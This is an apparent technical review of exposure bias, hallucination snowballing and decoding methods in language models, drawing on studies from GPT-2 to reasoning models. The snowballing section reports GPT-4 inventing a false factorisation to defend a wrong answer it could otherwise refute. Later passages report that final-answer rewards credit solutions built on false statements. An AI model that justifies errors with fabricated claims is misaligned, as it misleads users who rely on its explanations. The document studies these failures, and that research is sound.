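$$\ell(\text{prefix})=\sum_{w} o(w\mid\text{prefix})\,\log\frac{o(w\mid\text{prefix})}{p_\theta(w\mid\text{prefix})},$$

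where the sum covers every possible next token $w$. Averaging this over real prefixes gives $\epsilon$, and adding it up along the model's own texts gives the regret. The excess error is the percentage by which the regret exceeds $T\epsilon$, the total without accumulation.

The regret grew almost quadratically with length. The next table shows the excess error for each decoding method and the share of four-token sequences that repeated earlier ones. In human text, 3% of these sequences were repeats.

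| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

These figures are less alarming than the term "near-quadratic" suggests. For a text of 500 tokens, the upper limit on regret is 500 times the lower one, but the regret with greedy decoding was only 1.6 times the lower limit. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with a 1% error rate, the same ratio would give 1.6 expected mistakes, compared with limits of 1 and 100.

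Arora and colleagues argue that accumulated error explains the repetitive text, because the decoding method changes how GPT-2 writes but not its average error on real prefixes. However, they overlook that greedy decoding itself could cause some of the repetition. Even a perfect model, with no exposure bias and no regret by the team's definition, would write unnaturally if it always chose the most likely word, since people don't write that way.

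### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' different decoding methods can't fully explain their different results. He and colleagues sampled from the model's full probability distribution, and GPT-2's excess error was still 39% under the same method.

The measures respond differently to extreme errors. Suppose the true probability of a word is 20% and a model gives it 1%. In the formula used for GPT-2, this word contributes 0.60 to the error. If the model gives it 0.01% instead, the contribution rises to 1.52. Total variation, one of the distances that He and colleagues used, adds up the differences in probability and halves the result, so the word's contribution would rise only from 0.095 to 0.100. A few prefixes that lead to wildly overconfident predictions could therefore greatly increase the error in one study and barely affect the other.

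This sensitivity also weakens the link with theory. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound assumes that the error on each token is at most 1, but the error measured for GPT-2 can be larger.

The stand-ins for the true distribution differ too. In the next-token test by He and colleagues, the stand-in was the larger model that had generated the smaller model's training text. GPT-2 had not trained on text from its fine-tuned copy, so part of its measured error reflects the difference between general web text and Wikipedia. This difference may matter more once GPT-2 has drifted away from an encyclopedic style. When GPT-2 repeats the same sentence for the tenth time, the copy's predictions are also a doubtful guide to what a person would write next.

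Length may account for much of the remaining gap. The main swapped-prefix tests stopped at 60 tokens and some others at 80 and 100, while GPT-2's texts ran to 512. If the excess error at temperature 1 grew steadily to 39% over 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60 tokens, near the 1% to 4% that He and colleagues found. Their tests would have trouble detecting a small effect that grows slowly. Running both measures on the same model, with the same decoding, on texts of several thousand tokens would show whether such an effect exists.

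### Coherent text about events that never happened

Neither study checked whether the text was true. He and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in quality between continuations of real and model-written prefixes. One of their examples is an article about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. After the real prefix, the model wrote that in February 1942 he led a squadron recently withdrawn from service in France, although France had surrendered to Germany in 1940. After its own prefix, it described him as chief flying instructor at "Moth City". Both continuations are fluent, and comparing them can't reveal a fault they share.

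The samples from GPT-2 have the same problem. One prompt describes a captain's failed attempt to get his ship out of Savannah through the Union blockade during the American Civil War. In the real article, he then hands over the ship and returns to Europe. Arora and colleagues judged text sampled at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, and this setting also had the lowest excess error. Yet its continuation describes General Grant being arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish" and held prisoner in Atlanta by the Union Army, his own side. It also places Fort Laramie in Mississippi instead of Wyoming.

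Greedy decoding produced the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" and repeated it until the sample ended. The sentence contradicts the prompt, in which the attempt failed. The greedy text is much worse to read than the more coherent text, but it makes only one false claim instead of several.

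## Whether exposure bias leads to fabricated content

Most of the evidence that exposure bias makes models fabricate content, and not just repeat themselves or lose coherence, comes from machine translation. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) argued that a model trained only on correct prefixes relies on them too heavily. If it writes a wrong word, that word influences the rest of the translation more than the source sentence does.

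In one study, researchers trained German-English models on medical text, then tested them on medical text, law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. Two German speakers judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. The models hallucinated in 1% to 2% of their translations of medical text and in 33% to 35% of their translations of the other kinds. For example, a model translated a German line about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets.

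### Training on sampled translations

To test their explanation, Wang and Sennrich used a method called minimum risk training. The model writes several complete translations of a sentence, and the computer compares each one with the human reference. If $x$ is the source, $y$ the reference and $\tilde y$ a sampled translation, training minimises the expected loss, or risk:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{\tilde y}P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y).$$

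The loss $\Delta$ is one minus a version of the BLEU score, so it is low for translations that resemble the reference. The probabilities $P$ add up to one across the samples. If the model gives 60% to a good translation with a loss of 0.2 and 40% to an unrelated one with a loss of 0.9, the risk is 0.48. Changing the probabilities to 80% and 20% lowers the risk to 0.34, so training pushes the model toward the good translation.

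Wang and Sennrich first trained each model in the ordinary way and then continued with minimum risk training, using four sample translations per sentence. The model writes every prefix in these samples itself, which removes the mismatch between training and use. On text from outside medicine, the extra training cut the hallucination rate of their better model from 33% to 26%. A second model, trained without label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, improved from 35% to 29%. In one example, the German for "We found him" was translated as "Do not pass it" before the extra training and as "We have found it" afterward.

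About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. As with MIXER, the improvement may come from the new loss and not from training on the model's own prefixes, because the new loss directly penalizes a sentence about driving when the reference is a verse about denial. A comparison with scheduled sampling, which keeps the word-by-word loss, would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Why a wider search found more hallucinations

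Wang and Sennrich also looked at how the models scored text the models had not generated. For each source sentence outside medicine, they took the correct translation and a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They averaged the probability that the model gave to each token. The model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability for the first few tokens, but after that it gave the two about the same probability, even though the distractor was unrelated to the source.

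This result may arise partly because medical sentences are familiar to a model trained on medical text. But the pattern was similar when the source sentences were medical too. The main difference was a much stronger preference for the correct translation at the start, which would explain why the model rarely made errors on such text.

This pattern has an odd consequence for beam search, which returns the candidate with the highest total probability. Suppose the first token of a correct translation has a probability of 0.3 and the first token of a leaflet phrase has 0.05. Each of the nine tokens that follow has a probability of 0.5 in the correct translation and 0.7 in the stock phrase. The totals are

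$$0.3\times0.5^9\approx0.0006,\qquad 0.05\times0.7^9\approx0.002.$$

With a beam size of 1, the search drops the leaflet phrase at the first token and returns the correct translation. With a beam size of 50, the search may keep the phrase long enough to select it as the output. The table shows the share of hallucinated translations outside medicine.

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
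|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |
| Ordinary, without label smoothing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |

Hallucinations became more common as larger beam sizes helped the search find more probable translations, so the cause was the model's probabilities rather than search errors. Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations at every beam size. However, the judges read only 200 translations per model at beam sizes 1 and 50, so the 3-point gap at size 1 could be due to chance.

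### Measuring reliance on the source

Wang and Sennrich inferred that their models relied too much on the prefix, but they didn't measure it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, did so for English-French models. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the input tokens. At each step $t$, the shares satisfy

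$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1.$$

When the researchers replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if the replacement was a single token. Minimum risk training made the model more resistant. So did the much simpler method of replacing 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during ordinary training, which raised the source's share. The simpler method never shows the model its own output, so training with any unreliable prefix seems to help, as it did when Bengio and colleagues used random words.

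Two other results complicate the case against exposure bias. The model relied on the source more when it continued its own translations than when it continued human ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that model-written translations are simpler and therefore easier to continue. The danger comes from prefixes that no longer reflect the source, which are rare among those a model writes itself. Models also relied more on the source in general when they were trained on more data, from 1 million sentence pairs up to 30 million. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by adding data, without changing the training method.

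Voita and colleagues measured how much the source influences a model's predictions, but they did not measure hallucinations. A prediction can depend largely on the source and still mistranslate it.

### Uncertainty and bad sentence pairs as rival explanations

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) objected that these two studies show "only a tentative connection to exposure bias", and only for translation. They proposed that hallucinations start when a model is uncertain and falls back on words that were common in its training text.

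To test this, they used XSum's news summaries, in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. BART's average entropy was 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported words. But journalists wrote these summaries, so the result shows only that the model found unsupported details hard to predict, not that uncertainty made it invent any. Based on this idea, they built a remedy that favours words tied to the article whenever entropy is high. It raised one automatic score for faithfulness slightly and lowered another.

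The two explanations are compatible. Uncertainty could explain the first wrong word in a translation, and too much reliance on the prefix could explain the words after it. "Do not drive or use machines" looks like an example of both, since the phrase is common in medical text and the model completed it without regard to the source.

Minimum risk training also helps with a different problem. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, translated abstracts of medical articles. Some of the English texts in their training data began with a title in square brackets that was missing from the German. After ordinary training, their model translated one bracketed title about sleep quality as "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"), but after minimum risk training it translated the title properly.

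Saunders and Byrne call this a form of exposure bias, but most researchers would call it noisy data, because the fault is in the sentence pairs. If minimum risk training can repair damage from bad pairs, its success with Wang and Sennrich's models doesn't prove that exposure bias caused their hallucinations. Saunders and Byrne illustrate the repair with only two example sentences, and the model still left "Additional Case Study" untranslated in the second.

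### Defending a wrong answer

For large models, the closest thing to this evidence comes from research on "snowballing". Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It said no, explaining that 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. It therefore had the knowledge to reject the false multiplication, but produced it when justifying a wrong answer.

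The researchers built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a state had ever had a senator who attended a particular university, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. When a model answered wrongly, they picked out the false claim in its explanation and asked the same model about that claim in a new session. They later added Llama 2 and repeated the tests on updated versions of OpenAI's models. The table gives averages over the three sets.

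| Model | Wrong answers | False claims rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

The last column may overstate how well the models recognize false claims. Every claim they had to check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well. The results behind the averages also differ widely between tasks. In the first round, GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors.

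The first mistake in these answers has little to do with exposure bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time, and a Transformer probably cannot test a large number for primality in a single step. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-3.5's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, because the model worked through the problem before answering. The prompt helped less on harder questions that combined three problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of those wrong, and more than 65% of the wrong answers snowballed.

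Beam search did not help either. In principle, it could keep a candidate that starts with the right answer long enough for its better explanation to raise its score above the others. With ten candidates, Llama 2 made fewer mistakes about primes but more about senators, and its average error rate stayed at 67%.

### Whether larger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that larger models snowball faster. He had open models of different sizes write long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. Larger models made fewer false claims at the start of an answer, but their rate of false claims rose by a larger proportion by the end. These are his estimates for biographies by the Qwen3 family, with a last column that adds the rise to the starting rate.

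| Model size (billion weights) | False claims at the start | Rise by the end | Relative rise | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90.4% | 2.7 points | 3% | 93.1% |
| 1.7 | 82.5% | 7.1 points | 9% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 56.6% | 24.3 points | 43% | 80.9% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 17.7 points | 44% | 58.3% |
| 14 | 21.7% | 15.2 points | 70% | 36.9% |
| 32 | 20.3% | 22.3 points | 110% | 42.6% |

The claim depends on dividing the rise in false claims by the starting rate, which is lower for larger models. In percentage points, the rise doesn't grow steadily with model size above 4 billion weights. The smallest model had little room to get worse, since 90% of its claims were false at the start of its answers. The end of the largest model's answers is still more accurate than the beginning of the 4-billion-weight model's.

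The same is true of Chakrabarti's figures for consecutive claims. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the 0.6-billion-weight model followed a false claim with another one 80% of the time, and the 8-billion-weight model did so 50% of the time. After a true claim, the rates of false claims were 74% and 29%. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.08 for the smaller model and 1.71 for the larger one, but the larger model was less likely to make a false claim in both cases. Neighbouring claims may also be linked partly because they share a subject. For example, two sentences about an obscure person's childhood can both be wrong because the model has little information about it.

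Chakrabarti also intervened, changing a model's next-token probabilities whenever it diverged too far from a larger model. The change favoured tokens on which the two models' disagreement was close to its average. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, and he concludes that the cause is decoding, not training. The experiment shows that one false claim doesn't inevitably lead to more. But the adjustment uses the larger model's probabilities for every candidate token, so it may also supply some of the larger model's knowledge.

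All these models had at most 32 billion weights and answered with their reasoning mode off, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### Exposure bias or consistency

In the 2023 version of the snowballing paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested that models defend their mistakes because training teaches them to write text consistent with what came before. In the version published in 2024, they kept this explanation but added that snowballing is "likely the result of exposure bias".

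If exposure bias is the cause, the model handles false prefixes badly, whereas if consistency is the cause, it handles them as a human writer would. A web page that wrongly says "No, 9677 is not prime" is much more likely to go on to name a factor than to retract the statement. A model that predicted human text perfectly would have no exposure bias, by the chain-rule argument of He and colleagues, but it would still invent a factor.

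Published text rarely includes retractions like this, as the LessWrong discussion also noted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such text learn not to retract their mistakes, which would make snowballing partly a result of the training data.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how models respond to the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement is at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

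$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the error in the user's message}}.$$

A model that corrects 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The models could often correct a mistake in a user's message, but usually didn't correct the same mistake in their own reply.

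This result rules out the simplest version of the consistency explanation, in which a model stays consistent with any statement in its prefix. The model's response also depends on who made the statement, or possibly on whether a new turn has started. Tsui could not vary the two separately. The fine-tuning data probably explains this dependence. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hold on" in the example replies of several widely used datasets, and the typical reply contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical reply contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

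Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 replies from one of these datasets shrank its blind spot by 76%. The fine-tuning used ordinary teacher forcing on text written by another model, so the Llama model could improve without training on its own output. It needed examples in which a mistake comes before its correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

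The blind spot measured with planted errors overstates how many real mistakes a model could fix. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The snowballing tests found much higher rates because they asked about a single suspicious claim, which told the model where to look.

### Models that train on their own answers

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful solutions more likely. This is close to minimum risk training with a different score, since minimising an expected loss is the same as maximising an expected reward. During this training, the models routinely continue text they wrote themselves, so self-written prefixes are familiar to them even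 if they were unfamiliar to the translation models of 2020.

The kind of error that exposure bias predicts has become less of a problem. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Mistakes in earlier turns led to more mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. But according to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

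For models without this training, Sinha and colleagues found that a prompt to check their own work did not fully fix the problem. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, though it suits only tasks that don't depend on the older ones. It may also help by shortening the prompt, since *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models start fewer checks of their own work when the prompt contains a lot of extra text. Inserting "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered some of the lost accuracy. A model can therefore get worse over a long session even if it has no earlier mistakes to build on.

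Most of the evidence from 2025 suggests that reasoning models fabricate more than their non-reasoning counterparts. If exposure bias were a major cause of fabrication, they should also fabricate much less. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 with their reasoning counterparts on TruthfulQA and two other tests, and found much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several studies with similar results, and adds that reasoning models had more trouble declining unanswerable questions.

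The suspected cause of the increase is a reward that depends only on the final answer, so a solution earns full reward even if it reaches the right answer through a false statement. But some of the reasoning models in the comparison also hallucinated more, though they had not been through reinforcement learning themselves and had learned by teacher forcing from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Training a model on its own output therefore can't be the whole reason for the increase.

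The increase isn't inevitable, either. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the question as disputed. It cites work in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to raise it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning more than halved GPT-5's and Gemini 3's failures to recall facts. These comparisons change the reward, the data and the answer length as well as the prefixes, so none isolates exposure bias. They do show that removing the mismatch alone doesn't stop a model from making things up.

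Many fabrications also occur without an earlier error to trigger them. Kalai and colleagues predict errors from the difficulty of telling true statements from false ones. Their theory doesn't depend on next-word prediction, so it applies equally to a model with no exposure bias. They asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or the right year. The models' only context was a short, error-free question written by a person.

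## Temperature, sampling and false statements

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, the model gave three different dates in three attempts. Its weights did not change between attempts, so the variation most likely came from decoding, which drew different tokens from the same probabilities. Surveys list this randomness as a cause of hallucination, but turning it off would only have made the model repeat one date, which would almost certainly still have been wrong.

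### How temperature changes the probabilities

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides a model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $u_i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the trained probabilities as they are. Temperatures close to zero amount to greedy decoding, while very high ones make all tokens about equally likely (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*).

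Suppose the prefix is "The capital of Canada is", and the model gives "Ottawa" a score of 4, "Toronto" 3 and "Montreal" 1. If these were the only tokens, Ottawa's probability at a temperature of 1 would be $e^4$ divided by $e^4+e^3+e^1$, or 54.6 divided by 77.4. The table shows the results at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Ottawa | Toronto | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
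| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Lowering the temperature helps here because the most probable token is the true one. Suppose instead that the model associates Canada so strongly with Toronto that the first two scores are swapped. At a temperature of 0.5, the model answers "Toronto" 88% of the time and is right only 12% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it is right 33% of the time. Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order, so lowering it makes the top-ranked answer more likely, whether that answer is true or false.

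### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Raising the temperature would be a poor way to correct the model, because a real vocabulary has many more than three tokens. Krishnamurthy puts the usual size at 50,000 to 100,000. Suppose the model in the first example also gives 50,000 irrelevant tokens a score of −10 each. At a temperature of 1, each has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being picked, but their combined chance is about 3%. At a temperature of 2, their combined chance is 96%, and the model writes mostly gibberish.

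Even a 3% chance per token adds up over a whole text. If every position had the same probabilities, a 100-token text would have a 94% chance of containing at least one irrelevant token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these tokens the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. They asked GPT-2 to continue a story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Sampling from the full distribution produced a passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that say "Lunch, marge".

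Top-k and top-p sampling both remove the tail before the draw. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If $V$ is the set that remains, the new probabilities are

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in V}p_j}\quad\text{for tokens in }V,$$

and zero for all others. In the example with three cities and a temperature of 1, top-k with $k=2$ removes Montreal and raises Ottawa to 73%. Top-p with $p=0.9$ does the same, because Ottawa's 70.5% is not enough by itself and Toronto brings the total to 96.5%. With $p=0.7$, only Ottawa remains, and the result is the same as greedy decoding.

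Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because the number of reasonable next tokens varies widely. Hundreds of words could follow "She walked into the", but very few could follow "The capital of Canada is". A fixed $k$ of 40 would exclude good words in the first case and admit dozens of wrong ones in the second.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) also gives a theoretical reason why removing unlikely tokens works. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a probability above zero in the distribution of real text. This guarantee excludes nonsense but not common mistakes, since people do sometimes write, for example, that Toronto is the capital of Canada.

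Raising the temperature doesn't recreate the variety of human writing either. In an experiment with OLMo, an open model, *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the model's text was less varied than its training data, even at fairly high temperatures. At a temperature of about 1.9, the text was as varied as the training data, but its continuations less often resembled those in the data, and a separate language model assigned them lower probability.

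### Why the most probable text is often poor

Greedy decoding avoids the tail, but it does badly on long texts. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step.

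| Text | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k, $k=40$, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Full sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Once GPT-2 had repeated a phrase, it gave the phrase a higher probability the next time, which made the loop hard to leave. Human writing was much less predictable to the model than text generated by greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

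Beyond a certain point, more probable text is worse, a problem researchers call the likelihood trap. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports an extreme case from machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search method that always finds a model's most probable output, and ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German translation model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

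This happens partly because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose every token in a correct 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more probable. Longer sentences involve more multiplications, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty.

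Ordinary beam search produced no empty translations, because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. It scored 30.3 BLEU with ten candidates, compared with 2.1 for exact search and 29.3 for greedy decoding, which never compares whole translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length removed the preference for short outputs, but exact search still did slightly worse than beam search on the sentences used to compare them. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of this kind depend on their search making the right number of mistakes.

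Sampling gets out of the trap by sometimes choosing less probable tokens. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) includes a proof that, of all the ways to produce texts with a given amount of variety, applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts yields the most probable texts on average. Developers instead apply temperature to one token at a time, which isn't equivalent. The paper's human raters preferred top-p to both top-k and token-level temperature sampling, and they strongly disliked sampling from the full distribution.

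None of these results concern truth, because a looping text can repeat a true sentence and an empty translation contains no false statement. Developers adopted sampling to make text readable and varied, and other researchers then checked whether it also made the text less accurate.

### Checking generated sentences against Wikipedia

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, tested a model with 1.4 billion weights that was trained on news articles. They prompted it with the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017, then used an automatic fact-checker to classify the first five sentences of each continuation as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or neither.

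They also proposed a compromise called delayed beam search. In the version they tested, the model samples the first token of each sentence from the 100 most probable candidates, then completes the sentence by beam search. People checked the continuations of 200 prompts, with these results.

| Decoding method | Supported, out of all sentences | Supported, out of those supported or refuted | Repetitions |
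|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 27.2% | 41.4% | 16.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 32.5% | 42.2% | 35.6% |
| Delayed beam search | 35.4% | 50.2% | 25.0% |
| Beam search, 15 candidates | 44.6% | 64.6% | 38.7% |

Massarelli and colleagues concluded that sampling makes text less verifiable, but the human checkers found almost no difference in precision between top-k sampling and greedy decoding. Greedy decoding had more supported sentences overall, but it repeated itself more than twice as often. Excluding repeats, top-k had slightly more supported sentences, at 20.1% compared with 17.6%. The large improvement came from beam search, which compares several candidate texts, so removing randomness can't be the only cause.

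The gap was wider when measured by the automatic fact-checker, with a precision of 70.2% for top-k and 78.7% for greedy decoding. This is weaker evidence, because the fact-checker caught fewer than 6% of the sentences that people judged false. On the other hand, a $k$ of 2 allows very little randomness, since the model samples from only the two most probable tokens. Massarelli and colleagues observed that precision fell further with higher settings.

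The result for beam search isn't a general rule either. These prompts were about famous subjects, where the most probable sentence has a good chance of being true. In Wang and Sennrich's translation tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, a wider beam led to more hallucinations.

### Randomness in conversations

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) compared decoding methods on a task where the model is given source facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to hold conversations using facts from a knowledge graph, for example that Roald Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. For each decoding method, three people judged each of 300 replies and marked a reply as hallucinated if the facts did not support it. One hallucinated reply credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which H. G. Wells wrote.

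| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21% | 69% | 10% |
| Beam search | 26% | 68% | 6% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 32% | 65% | 4% |
| Top-p, $p=0.5$ | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| Top-k, $k=20$ | 40% | 55% | 5% |

Top-k sampling led to almost twice as many hallucinated replies as greedy decoding, a gap far too large to be chance. But the two top-p settings had nearly the same rate, although $p=0.5$ allows much less randomness than $p=0.9$, which suggests that randomness alone does not determine the rate. Part of greedy decoding's advantage came from replies such as "I don't know about that", which the judges classed as generic.

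About 55% of the human replies in the fine-tuning data mentioned people, places or works that neither the conversation nor the related facts supported. Greedy decoding produced hallucinations much less often than this, probably because an unsupported detail could be any of many different names, and none is as likely as the name in the source. Sampling sometimes picks one of those less likely names. In this case, noisy data and random decoding together caused hallucinations, and lowering the randomness hid some of the damage from the data.

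In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied whether making a model keep to the documents it retrieved would make its text less fluent, and whether this effect would be smaller in larger models.

### How many errors remain without randomness

The most informative comparison is in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). Lee, Ping and colleagues tested five models, from 126 million to 530 billion weights, all trained on the same text. They gave each model an opening sentence to continue and extracted the names, dates and numbers from the result. They counted an item as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the error rates after true opening sentences.

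| Model size (weights) | Greedy decoding | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 15.1 points |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 13.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.6 points |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 12.5 points |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 12.5 points |

These results are the best evidence that randomness adds factual errors, because sampling raised the error rate at every model size. For the largest model, greedy decoding removed only a little over a third of the errors, so randomness does not explain most of them. The largest model made fewer errors with sampling than the 1.3-billion-weight model made with greedy decoding, so a better model mattered more than a stricter decoding rule.

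The 530-billion-weight model's errors under greedy decoding included attributing *The Best of Me*, a Nicholas Sparks novel, to Gayle Forman. Both are American novelists, and Lee and colleagues describe their books as similar. The model also stated that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister, which the researchers class as a random fabrication. Random sampling cannot explain either mistake, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

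A false opening sentence in the prompt also raised the largest model's error rate by about 7 points under both decoding methods.

The scores have two weaknesses. A true name counts as an error if the particular Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. Greedy decoding may also score better because of repetition, since a model that keeps repeating one supported sentence has few opportunities for new errors. In one example, the largest model kept repeating the same American Cancer Society estimate of lung cancer cases. The error score agreed well with one researcher's fact-checking, with a correlation of −0.77, but less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers, at −0.46.

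Lee and colleagues also reduced errors through training. They suspected that models learn wrong associations because developers cut training documents into pieces. A sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" doesn't show who "he" is if the name is in another piece. Lee and colleagues therefore put the title of each Wikipedia article in front of every sentence in it and continued training the models on the result. They scored the models only on the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to be.

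This cut the largest model's error rate from 33.3% to 18.3% with the same top-p sampling. The new rate is lower than the original model's under greedy decoding. Training the 1.3-billion-weight model on ordinary Wikipedia text barely changed its error rate, so the improvement did not come simply from more exposure to accurate text.

### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

An error usually enters a sentence at a particular point. "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no mistake, and the model could have opened the sentence in many other ways without writing anything false. The next few words decide whether the statement is true. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which starts each sentence with an ordinary top-p setting and lowers it with every token. For token $t$ of a sentence, the setting is

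$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}.$$

Here $p$ is the starting value, $\lambda$ controls how fast it falls, and $\omega$ is the lowest value it can reach. With $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$, the setting is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token until the next sentence begins, when it returns to 0.9.

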